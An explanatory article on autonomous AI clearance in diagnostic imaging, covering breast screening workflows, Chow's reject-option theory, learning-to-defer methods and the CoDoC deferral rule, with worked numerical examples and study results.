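# Dividing diagnostic cases between autonomous AI and human readers by AI confidence

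## How cases are divided between AI and human readers

In autonomous clearance, an artificial intelligence (AI) system's result of "normal" or "benign" closes a diagnostic case without a human looking at the images. Usually the AI settles only the studies (a study is the set of images from one examination) that it scores as confidently normal, and passes the others to human readers or to the usual clinical workflow. Passing a case on is called deferral, and the rule that determines from the AI's output whether the AI or a human settles a case is the deferral rule. Researchers and health services have tried such divisions on screening mammograms, chest radiographs and images of skin lesions. Breast screening is the easiest example to follow because its human workflow is so regular.

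### One mammogram, two routes

BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, invites women aged 50 to 69 for screening every two years. A radiographer takes two X-ray views of each breast. Two radiologists then read the images independently and score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy). If both readers score both breasts 1, the woman gets a normal result. If either reader gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists decide at a consensus meeting whether to call her back for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in 2024, 7.2% of the programme's examinations went to consensus, 3.2% ended in a recall, and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. The median read took 25 seconds.

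Double reading is the standard in most organised European breast screening programmes. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest it over single reading, with disagreements settled by consensus or a third reader (arbitration). Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would necessarily bring back more healthy women, as the European Commission notes in its background document.

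In a workflow with autonomous clearance, the software first checks whether the AI can read the images at all. In a Scottish evaluation, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), 1,260 examinations, or 10.4%, fell under the AI system's exclusion criteria. Humans have to read such cases whatever the deferral rule. For the rest, the AI produces a score for how likely disease is, and the software compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the normal result goes out and no radiologist opens the images. If it is at or above the threshold, two radiologists read the examination, as they would without autonomous clearance.

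The threshold has to be chosen, since the score does not determine it. In the Scottish evaluation, the vendor supplied four preset thresholds, ranging from the one with the fewest false alarms to the one with the fewest missed cancers.

### The basic measures

The figures in the table are invented but close to real ones. A review of 13 studies, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), puts the typical yield of a European programme at about 50 cancers per 10,000 screens. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme found 69.9–71.7% of cancers even with double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that 98.5% of healthy women were not recalled in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported reading. The table splits the same 10,000 examinations twice, first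 by the outcome of double reading and then by AI score.

| | With cancer | Without cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading: recalled | 42 | 158 | 200 |
| Double reading: not recalled | 18 | 9,782 | 9,800 |
| AI score at or above the threshold | 57 | 4,943 | 5,000 |
| AI score below the threshold | 3 | 4,997 | 5,000 |
| All examinations | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test detects. For double reading, it is 42 of 60, or 70%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who get a normal result, here 9,782 of 9,940, or 98.4%. Negative predictive value is the share of people with a normal result who don't have the disease, here 9,782 of 9,800 women, or 99.8%. The recall rate, the share of screened women called back, is 2.0%. The cancer detection rate, which programmes state per 1,000 examinations, is 4.2.

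Some of the 18 missed cancers will cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the next screen is due. Cancers diagnosed in this period after a negative screen are called interval cancers. Others will not be found until the next round, so nobody can know a programme's sensitivity on the day of the screen. De Vries and colleagues published before they had three years of follow-up, so they could not give the true sensitivity of either the readers or the AI.

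At the threshold in the table, the AI's sensitivity is 95% (57 of 60) and its specificity is only 50% (4,997 of 9,940). That specificity is adequate for sorting cases, because a healthy woman who scores above the threshold just gets an ordinary human reading. It would be far too low if the AI alone decided who might have cancer, since half of all women would come back for tests.

The key measure is the miss rate among cleared cases, which is the share of cases cleared by the AI that have disease. Here it is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%, which corresponds to a negative predictive value of 99.94%. This value is high mainly because cancer is rare among the people screened. If 5,000 of these examinations were cleared at random, about 30 cancers would be missed, and the negative predictive value would still be 99.4%. In screening, a value above 99% is therefore weak evidence on its own that the AI clears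 cases accurately.

This division probably misses fewer than three additional cancers, because double reading would have missed some of the three anyway. Suppose the radiologists would have found one of them, and that 30 of their 158 false alarms were among the cleared examinations. The new workflow would then find 41 cancers instead of 42, spare 30 healthy women a recall, and need 10,000 first reads instead of 20,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against recalls and reading hours, which can't be determined from the table.

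### Which cases the AI settles and who reads the rest

The workflow just described is normal triage, in which the AI may only clear low-scoring studies and humans decide all the others. Some papers call it gate-keeper triage.

Decision referral lets the AI decide both confidently normal and confidently suspicious cases. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed it for mammography in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their system scores each examination between 0 and 1. Scores below a lower threshold count as confidently normal, and scores above an upper threshold count as confidently suspicious. The rest of the examinations go to a radiologist, who does not see how the AI classified them. In the product they envisaged, a human would still make the final decision on confident cases, by accepting a prefilled normal report or responding to a warning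 about a suspicious case. Their simulation omitted that step and treated every confident classification as final, which makes it relevant to autonomous clearance.

How many people read a deferred case is a separate choice. The review by Sossavi and colleagues contains an example of each combination, all of them simulations on stored examinations:

- Yala and colleagues, in the United States, had the AI clear everything below a cut-off and left the rest to one radiologist.
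- Dahlblom and colleagues, in Malmö, cleared scores up to 3 on a scale that ends at 10 and kept two readers for everything else.
- Leibig and colleagues, with German data, automated both ends and gave the middle to one reader.
- Lauritzen and colleagues, in Denmark, cleared scores below 5, recalled women automatically above 9.989, and kept double reading in between.

The effect of deferring uncertain cases to one reader depends on how many readers a programme normally uses. American programmes normally use one radiologist per mammogram, so a deferred case gets usual care. European programmes normally use two, so deferral to one reader removes one human from the uncertain cases as well as two from the easy ones. If detection then changes, it is hard to tell which removal caused the change. Deferring to the full double-reading workflow makes the cause easier to identify, because every deferred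 case gets the same double reading it would have had without AI. Any loss in detection must then come from the cases the AI settled or from readers behaving differently, as discussed below.

Two similar arrangements are easily confused with these, but in both a human still reads every examination, so the AI clears none on its own. AI can replace one of the two readers, or it can decide whether one human or two will read an examination. MASAI used the second arrangement, and new Italian guidelines suggest it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. "Triage" is the usual word for this arrangement as well as for autonomous clearance. Sossavi and colleagues pool MASAI with studies in which the AI clears examinations alone, so their average for "triage" is not an average for autonomous clearance.

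Official advice in Europe does not support leaving mammograms without a human reader. The European Commission's guidelines, in the version printed in July 2026, suggest adding AI support to double reading and suggest against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence. Hovda and colleagues understand the European Union's AI Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care, but they think a definition of "overseen" could still allow AI-only reading of low-risk mammograms.

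### AI that only advises and AI that only reorders the queue

Most AI in radiology is advisory. It marks suspicious areas or displays a score while a radiologist reads the study, and the radiologist decides. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) treat this as the proper role of all current commercial tools, describing them as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule. Advisory AI may shorten a read, but it does not reduce the number of reads, because someone must still open every study to see the advice.

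Queue reordering is an even more modest use of AI. The AI moves suspicious studies to the top of the worklist, and humans still read all of them. A wrong low score delays the reading of a study but doesn't prevent it. Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, credit AI triage tools with meaningful reductions in time to diagnosis. They set a substantially higher bar for AI that runs autonomously on routine studies than for AI that works alongside a radiologist. The higher bar makes sense because, in autonomous clearance, no radiologist reads a study that wrongly gets a low score.

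### The two motives

One motive for dividing cases is that readers are scarce and most of the studies they read are normal. Yao and Chae (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that double reading effectively doubles the labour, although the vast majority of examinations are negative. The shortage extends well beyond breast screening. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultants than it needs, a shortfall of about 2,300 doctors, and forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. The census also gives reason to doubt that ordinary AI tools will close the gap. More than half of departments use AI to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those report no effect on their workload, which is roughly what one would expect if a human still has to open every study.

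The time saved is easy to overstate, though. Hovda and colleagues estimated that Norwegian radiologists spend 6.5 person-years reading screening mammograms, allowing a generous one minute per read. That is 9% of the total work of radiologists at the breast centres. Halving the reads by having AI replace one of the two readers would save about 3.3 person-years. Having AI clear half of all examinations would remove just as many reads, but perhaps save less time, since clearly normal mammograms are probably quicker to read. A recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time, and by their estimate, a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the whole saving. Letting AI clear cases could therefore increase radiologists' total work if it made them more nervous about the remaining cases and they recalled more patients.

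The other motive for dividing cases is that AI output can bias the people who see it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, and *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns that it can weaken readers' ability to oversee the AI. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that even very experienced readers' share of correct ratings in that experiment fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If wrong suggestions can mislead readers this much, the argument for requiring a human check of every case is weaker.

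As an alternative to autonomous clearance, De Vries and colleagues showed readers the AI's opinion only if double reading had ended without a recall and the AI disagreed. This keeps the AI from influencing the original readings and has humans read every case. However, it added 6% to the reading workload, so it does not relieve the shortage of readers.

### What is gained and lost when no human looks

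No radiologist reads the cases that the AI clears on its own. If the AI wrongly clears a cancer, its reassuring label can't lead a radiologist to dismiss a shadow she would otherwise have pursued, but there is also no radiologist to correct the error.

The harm from wrongly cleared cases depends on what readers would have done with them. When AI only advises, a wrong "normal" does harm only if the reader accepts it, whereas under autonomous clearance every wrong "normal" stands, at least for the time being. The extra cancers missed by removing the reader are therefore those that the AI clears and a reader would have caught. In the table, the AI clears three cancers, and unaided readers would have found one of them; readers who had seen the AI's low score might not have found even that one. Removing the reader adds few missed cancers if the AI misses only faint ones that people also miss,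 but more if it misses cancers that a radiologist would find obvious. Average accuracy does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Errors at the two ends of the scale also differ in how soon they are caught. If the AI in a decision-referral workflow recalls a healthy woman by mistake, a radiologist examines her at an assessment appointment and sends her home. The mistake causes her an anxious wait and takes an hour of the clinic's time. A woman with cancer whom the AI clears is not called in for assessment, so the error is found only when she develops symptoms or at her next screen, two years later in Norway and three in the United Kingdom.

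The division also does not shield readers from the AI entirely. Even with the score hidden, a radiologist who knows how cases are divided can infer from a deferral that the AI did not confidently classify the study as normal. Among the 5,000 deferred examinations in the table, 57 are cancers, a prevalence of 1.1%, against 0.6% in the whole group. Decision referral weakens this hint because it removes the most suspicious studies as well as the most normal ones. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the studies left for the radiologist had about the same prevalence of cancer as the screened population.

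## The theory of when an AI should defer

The usual way to weigh reading time against missed disease goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise printed characters. In 1970 Chow worked out when such a machine should decline to classify a character. Researchers call this the reject option.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier can give one of two answers or abstain. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a fixed loss of c. Chow's rule, as stated in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), is that the classifier should abstain whenever its expected loss from answering is at least c.

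*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that, for two classes, the rule reduces to two cut-offs on p, the probability of disease. The classifier should answer "disease" if p is above 1 − c, answer "healthy" if p is below c, and abstain in between. If c is 0.2, it abstains when p is between 20% and 80%. It answers "disease" whether p is 88% or 96%, so it only needs to place each case on the correct side of each cut-off.

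Decision referral has the same structure, with a threshold at each end. Normal triage uses only the lower threshold, and a miss is far worse than an unnecessary read. If p is the probability of disease and L(miss) is the loss from missing it, the expected loss from clearing a case is p × L(miss). If the only loss from abstaining is that of one human read, L(read), the AI should clear a case when p is below L(read) / L(miss). A programme that counts a miss as 2,000 times as bad as a read would therefore clear cases with a risk below 1 in 2,000.

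Abstaining more often brings diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes in discussing Chow's result. A classifier that follows Chow's rule abstains on its most doubtful cases first, so each further abstention prevents fewer errors.

Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule did badly when the probability estimates were far off. The fixed cost c is also a problem for diagnosis, because it would suit rejected cases that went to someone who never erred, and radiologists miss cancers and recall healthy women.

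### Adding a reader who also errs

Suppose the reader detects a share s of the cancers (the sensitivity) and recalls a share f of the healthy women. The two ways of handling a case then have these expected costs:

Clearing: p × C(miss)

Reading: C(read) + p × (1 − s) × C(miss) + (1 − p) × f × C(false recall)

Subtracting the reader's own misses from both sides gives the clearance rule. The AI should clear a case when

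p × s × C(miss) < C(read) + (1 − p) × f × C(false recall)

The left side is the expected benefit of a read, and the right side is its expected cost, including the false alarms it causes.

An example reader has s = 0.8 and f = 0.03, with invented costs of 1 for a read, 20 for a false recall and 2,000 for a miss. The left side is then 1,600p and the right side is 1 + 0.6 × (1 − p). They are equal at p = 1.6 / 1,600.6, or almost exactly 1 cancer per 1,000 examinations. With a perfect reader, the formula reduces to Chow's rule and the cut-off is 1 in 2,000. The reader's errors therefore double the highest risk at which clearance is worthwhile.

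| Assumption changed | Cut-off, cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Reader finds 90% of cancers | 0.89 |
| Reader finds 90% and recalls only 1% of healthy women | 0.67 |
| A miss costs 4,000 | 0.50 |
| A false recall costs 60 | 1.75 |
| Reader finds only 40% of cancers | 2.00 |

A better reader lowers the cut-off because each read does more good. Doubling the weight given to a miss halves the cut-off. The row where a false recall counts as 60 reads is probably closer to the Norwegian estimates of an hour per recall and at most a minute per read, which leave out the woman's anxiety.

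The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how heavily a policy weighs a missed cancer. Suppose a programme has humans read cases with a risk of 1 in 10,000, and its readers are like the one in the example. Under the rule, this makes sense only if the programme counts a missed cancer as equivalent to at least 20,000 human reads. Some people may accept that figure, but stating it makes it easier to see where people disagree.

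The cut-off applies to the riskiest case the AI clears, so the average risk among cleared cases is lower. In the invented table in the previous section, the average was 0.6 per 1,000. Clearing those 5,000 examinations missed one additional cancer, which is weighted as 2,000 reads, but saved 10,000 reads and 30 false recalls, which together equal 10,600 reads under the same weights. The division is worthwhile unless a missed cancer is weighted as more than 10,600 reads.

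The same method gives an upper threshold for decision referral. Direct recall by the AI avoids the cost of a read and the risk that a reader dismisses a real cancer, but each recall of a healthy woman costs 20. With the original figures, direct recall has a lower expected cost than a read once a woman's risk exceeds about 4.4%. At that threshold, more than 95 of every 100 women recalled would be healthy. If a false recall costs 60, the threshold rises to about 12.5%.

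All of this requires p to be a real probability, but an AI system's score often isn't one. The section "How the clearance threshold is chosen and checked" covers how a programme turns scores into a working cut-off.

### Why low confidence is not enough

The worked example used one value of s and one of f for all cases. If readers really were equally good at every kind of case, the AI would need to know only p, and a single threshold on an accurate score would give the best division. But suppose two women both have a risk of 1.5 per 1,000. Readers find 90% of cancers in women like the first and 40% in women like the second, perhaps because dense breast tissue hides tumours. According to the table, a reader should see the first woman's mammogram and the AI should clear the second's. No threshold on p can separate them. (The second woman might be better served by a different test, which the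 rule leaves out of account.)

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the general condition. They studied cascades, in which a cheap classifier can pass a case to a more expensive one, but their result also applies when a human takes the second place. If all errors are equally bad and deferral costs c, the best rule is to defer when

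P(second decision-maker is right) − P(first is right) > c

The AI's confidence estimates only one of these two probabilities. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about a difficult image and the radiologist has a 55% chance, the AI should keep the case despite its low confidence. On another image, the AI has a 90% chance and the radiologist 99%, so deferral is worthwhile if c is below 0.09. A rule based on confidence alone would defer the first image before the second.

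The AI's confidence is enough to decide which cases to defer when ranking cases by the AI's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the human, such as when the human is equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe situations in which confidence is not enough. The second decision-maker may be a specialist who is excellent on some cases and poor on others. The labels may be so noisy that neither can do better than chance, so deferring wastes a read. And if the new cases differ from the training data, the AI's confidence may be wrong.

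There is evidence from real doctors that the difference matters. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used photographs of the retina that several doctors had graded for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They treated the grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion as correct. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the AI's about 4%, while the best division of images between them had an error rate of about 3.5%. Doctors were more likely than the AI to be right on only about 5% of the images. Some of the gain came from shifting grading effort from the automated images to the remaining ones.

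Raghu and colleagues tried several ways to choose which images to automate. Using only the AI's uncertainty beat both the AI alone and the doctors alone, so confidence is useful. A rule that predicted the doctors' errors as well as the AI's did better. Ranking images by the actual difference in errors, which nobody could know in advance, did much better still. For autonomous clearance, the most relevant finding may be the size of the group on which the AI made no errors, which was 35% of images when ranked by uncertainty and 44% when ranked by predicted errors.

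### Learning to defer

If a good deferral rule depends on the human's errors, it makes sense to learn the rule from examples of human decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and called it "learning to defer". Their example is an AI that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty.

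Their training objective is the loss of the whole system. For each training case, let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The loss to minimise is then the sum over all cases of

(1 − r) × loss of the AI's answer + r × loss of the human's answer

Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to the older problem of learning to reject if the human's loss is the same on every case. They then tested what happens when the loss varies, using real court and health insurance records but simulated decision-makers. In one simulation, they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers for male patients. The trained system deferred relatively more cases from the group on which the decision-maker was reliable. A rule based only on thresholds for the AI's score couldn't have made this adjustment, because it had no information about which group a case belonged to.

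Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method a firmer mathematical basis. They start from a simple count of errors: the AI's when it decides and the human's when it defers. The ideal rule for this count is to defer when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI. But a count of errors changes in jumps, and neural networks learn by following smooth slopes. The two authors therefore add "defer" as one more possible output and use a smooth substitute for the count, known as a surrogate loss:

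−log q(correct diagnosis) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

Here q is the network's score for each output, and the scores sum to 1. If the human was wrong on a case, the second term is zero and the network learns the diagnosis as any classifier would. If the human was right, the network can also reduce its loss by raising its score for "defer". Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the ideal rule.

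Each training case must include a human decision as well as an image and a correct diagnosis. Human decisions are expensive to collect, but the formula uses only whether the human was right. In a test on everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag therefore trained a model on a small set of human answers to predict when people err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing data. Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could also come from many people, since decision-makers tend to share patterns of error. In a clinic, pooling decisions this way would give a rule suited to the average reader, which may not suit the radiologist on duty.

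Training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly helps most when the classifier's capacity is limited. Suppose an AI can draw only a straight line between diseased and healthy cases, and the human is excellent on one of two patient groups. An AI trained on everyone may find a line that suits neither group. Joint training can leave the first group to the human and fit the line to the second. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, the best joint version beat a method that estimated AI and human confidence separately and then compared them, by 6.4 percentage points on average.

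Mozannar and Sontag also tested joint training on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest radiographs. Their simulated expert was always right when the patient had a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a diseased case scores higher than a healthy one. Across five findings, the best value from joint training was about 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the best from comparing the AI's confidence with the expert's. Using the AI's confidence alone did worst. Positives were rare and the AI was very confident in its negatives, so this method never deferred a case the AI had called negative, and the expert never saw the positives the AI had missed. Autonomous clearance carries the same risk because it also relies on the AI's confident negatives.

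### Deferral rules for an AI that stays fixed

Joint training is often impractical because a hospital that buys an AI system usually can't retrain it, and retraining a large model may be too expensive anyway. In two-stage methods, the developer trains the classifier in the usual way, freezes it, and then trains the deferral rule. CoDoC, a deferral rule learned from past cases, is a two-stage method described in its own section below.

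In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and colleagues designed surrogate losses for the second stage and proved bounds on how far the resulting rule can fall short of the best available one. The penalty for deferring to an expert can include both the expert's errors and a consultation fee. The ideal rule, as given in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), is much the same as before. The system should defer when the fixed classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the fee.

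Freezing the classifier may lose little. In theory, the best classifier is the same with or without a human to defer to, provided it is flexible enough, because it should give its best answer on any case it keeps. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared its two-stage method with training a classifier and a separate deferral network together. The average results differed by less than 0.001, and neither method was consistently better. Joint training can even make the classifier less accurate when each read carries a fee. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains that including this fee in the usual surrogate losses blurs the labels from which the classifier learns.

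### A third option: showing the reader the AI's output

A deferral rule can also choose among several ways of using a human. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the general principle, which is to choose the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee. A radiologist who sees the AI's output can count as a different expert from the same radiologist without it.

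In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (September 2026), Sun, Strong and Noble tested a rule with three options: the AI decides alone, a human decides alone, or a human decides after seeing the AI's output. They kept the AI fixed. Their main dataset was Collab-CXR, which has 324 chest radiographs that radiologists assessed both with and without AI assistance. Different combinations of radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one composite reader. They used the 14 findings that had AI predictions.

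They repeated the test on CheXpert and on another chest radiograph collection, VinDr-CXR. Neither collection has readings by AI-assisted humans, so the researchers simulated those readings and the AI's answers by flipping correct labels at rates that varied by finding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | AI alone | Human alone | Human shown AI output | Best rule with two options | Best rule with three options |
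|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 97.5 |
| CheXpert | 91.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |

On Collab-CXR, the best three-option rule deferred 38.2% of cases. A small neural network with an ordinary loss did better than one with a formal learning-to-defer loss. Ordinary learning to defer, which has two options, did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset, though the three-option rule had more to learn from the same images and did well.

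The gain on Collab-CXR is large, but it may have little to do with sorting patients. A version of the rule that received only the name of the finding, and nothing about the image or the AI's answer, was also 97.5% accurate. Such a rule must treat a given finding the same way in every patient, for instance by always leaving fractures to the AI and another finding to the human. If it defers even one finding, a human has to open every image, so the AI can't clear any study alone. Accuracy also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas the worked example above treated a miss as 100 times as bad.

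Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the third option. They ran the experiment with 227 radiologists that produced the Collab-CXR readings, then calculated the best way to divide cases given the AI's prediction and the cost of radiologists' time. The best division gave most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance, because the radiologists combined the AI's predictions poorly with their own judgement. If they had combined the two correctly, the best division would have given many more cases to AI-assisted radiologists.

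## CoDoC, a deferral rule learned from past cases

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, is a two-stage method that learns when to accept a diagnostic AI's answer, without changing the AI itself. Complementarity here means that AI and humans err on different cases, so a good division of cases can do better than either alone. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) tested the method on mammograms and chest radiographs in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. Google funded the study and employed most of the team.

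All of CoDoC's results come from simulations. The team took clinicians' past decisions and calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided some of the cases instead. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical".

### What the rule learns from

To fit the rule, a hospital runs its AI on a set of past cases, the tuning set, which should be separate from the cases used to train the AI. For each case, the hospital records the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up. Because CoDoC needs neither the images nor access to the AI's inner workings, it suits commercial products, which regulators often require manufacturers to keep in a fixed form. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil, a few hundred examples are typically enough, and the software runs on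 a single computer.

CoDoC uses these records to work out which scores to defer. The resulting rule is usually decision referral, with clinicians judging the deferred cases without the AI. CoDoC's results therefore include both automatic recalls and automatic clearances.

### The advantage function

Let θ be the score at which the AI, working alone, would switch from "no disease" to "disease". CoDoC looks for the deferral rule that maximises

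λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity matters. Each case contributes separately to this total, so the best rule can consider one score at a time. It should defer cases with a given score if the clinicians' decisions on them would raise the total.

Below θ, the AI's answer is "no disease", so deferral changes the outcome only when the clinicians answer "disease". That is a gain if the patient has the disease and a loss if not. The advantage of deferring at score z is therefore

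A(z) = λ × P(score z, clinicians answer "disease" | disease) − (1 − λ) × P(score z, clinicians answer "disease" | no disease)

From θ upwards, the AI's answer is "disease", and deferral matters only when the clinicians disagree:

A(z) = (1 − λ) × P(score z, clinicians answer "no disease" | no disease) − λ × P(score z, clinicians answer "no disease" | disease)

Dvijotham and colleagues call this the advantage function, and CoDoC defers wherever it is positive. Calculating it requires the score distribution for each of four groups: diseased patients the clinicians caught, diseased patients they missed, healthy patients they cleared and healthy patients they flagged.

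In an invented example, a tuning set has 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, θ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5. The table shows effects in percentage points for four score ranges.

| Score | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Change in sensitivity if deferred | Change in specificity if deferred | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2 (readers found 1) | 7,000 (readers recalled 140) | +0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
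| 0.4–0.5 | 10 (readers found 7) | 300 (readers recalled 15) | +3.5 | −0.15 | +1.68 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8 (readers missed 3) | 300 (readers cleared 270) | −1.5 | +2.7 | +0.60 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 90 (readers missed 15) | 40 (readers cleared 20) | −7.5 | +0.2 | −3.65 |

The AI clears cases in the lowest range, recalls those in the highest, and sends the two middle ranges to readers. Raising λ to 0.7 makes the readers' advantage in the third range negative, because the three cancers they missed then outweigh the 270 false alarms they avoided. The AI would then recall every woman in that range directly.

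A λ of 0.5 weights a missed cancer much more heavily than a false recall, because sensitivity is measured among women with cancer and specificity among the much larger number without it. The British test data described below included about 61 women without cancer for each woman with it, so λ = 0.5 gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 61 false recalls. The ratio of 100 to 1 in the earlier worked example corresponds to a λ of about 0.62.

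Below θ, the rule is the clearance rule from that example with two changes. It puts no penalty on a human read, although CoDoC can add one for deferring. It also lets the readers' sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with the AI's score, which allows CoDoC to exploit complementarity. CoDoC can exploit only the complementarity that varies with the score, because two women with the same score always get the same treatment.

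### Too many equally good thresholds

Leibig and colleagues had already used a simpler method for decision referral. They tried pairs of thresholds on stored cases and kept the pair with the best results. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search and object that a small tuning set usually has many pairs tied for best.

Only cases where exactly one of the AI and the reader is right affect the search. Suppose that only the AI is right on cases with scores of 0.12 and 0.78, and only the reader is right on cases at 0.31, 0.40 and 0.52. The rule should defer the last three and leave the first two to the AI. Any lower threshold between 0.12 and 0.31 does this when combined with any upper threshold between 0.52 and 0.78. All these pairs perform identically on the stored cases but could perform very differently on new patients, a problem called underspecification. Most women in a screening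 programme have low scores, so a lower threshold of 0.13 might send readers far more mammograms than one of 0.30.

CoDoC smooths the data before setting its thresholds. It uses a standard technique called kernel density estimation, which replaces each stored case with a small hump centred on its score, then adds up the humps to make a continuous curve for each of the four groups. The thresholds are the scores at which the advantage function calculated from these curves crosses zero. Threshold search amounts to the same calculation without the smoothing.

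Very narrow humps bring back the original ambiguity, and very wide ones blur real differences between scores. Dvijotham and colleagues tried several widths and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. Smoothing assumes that cases with similar scores behave similarly, which seems reasonable, and the validation data are used to choose how similar the scores must be. The resulting threshold is therefore not uniquely correct.

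On the large British and tuberculosis datasets, the two methods gave nearly identical results. Smoothing did better on new cases from a smaller American dataset that had only 26 cancers for tuning. A national screening programme with years of records would therefore probably gain little from smoothing, but a single hospital might gain a lot. But smoothing can't do much about the rarest cases. In the invented table, two more cancers in the lowest range, both found by readers, would make the advantage there slightly positive and send more than 7,000 women to readers.

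### Breast screening in the United Kingdom

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months, long enough to include cancers found between screens or at the next one. The tuning data contained 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers. The team used about a fifth of the data to fit the rule and the rest to choose among versions of it.

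In the main published result, CoDoC sent deferred cases to full double reading and produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, at the same false-negative rate, while reducing clinicians' work by 66%. Reads per woman, including arbitration, fell from 2.1 to 0.7, which implies that humans looked at roughly a third of the mammograms.

The table gives the preprint's figures for this test and three others, each with CoDoC tuned to improve specificity. Each cell shows sensitivity, then specificity, in percent.

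| Setting | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC | Reduction in human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 | 66% |
| UK, deferring to the first reader only | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 | 85% |
| US community screening centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 50.0 / 91.2 | 55% |
| US, NYU Langone Health | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 | 53% |

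Based on the specificities in the first row, the gain seems somewhat smaller than the headline figure. False positives fell by about 21%, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, and recalls fell by 15%, from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women screened. These are still substantial improvements, and detection was slightly better, at about 283 of the 414 cancers compared with 280 for double reading.

Dvijotham and Cemgil say the reduction came "without missing any true positives", but the figures support this only for the total number of cancers found. Two workflows can find the same number of cancers in different women, so the AI may have cleared some women whose cancers the readers found. The workflow totals also do not give the miss rate among the cases the AI cleared.

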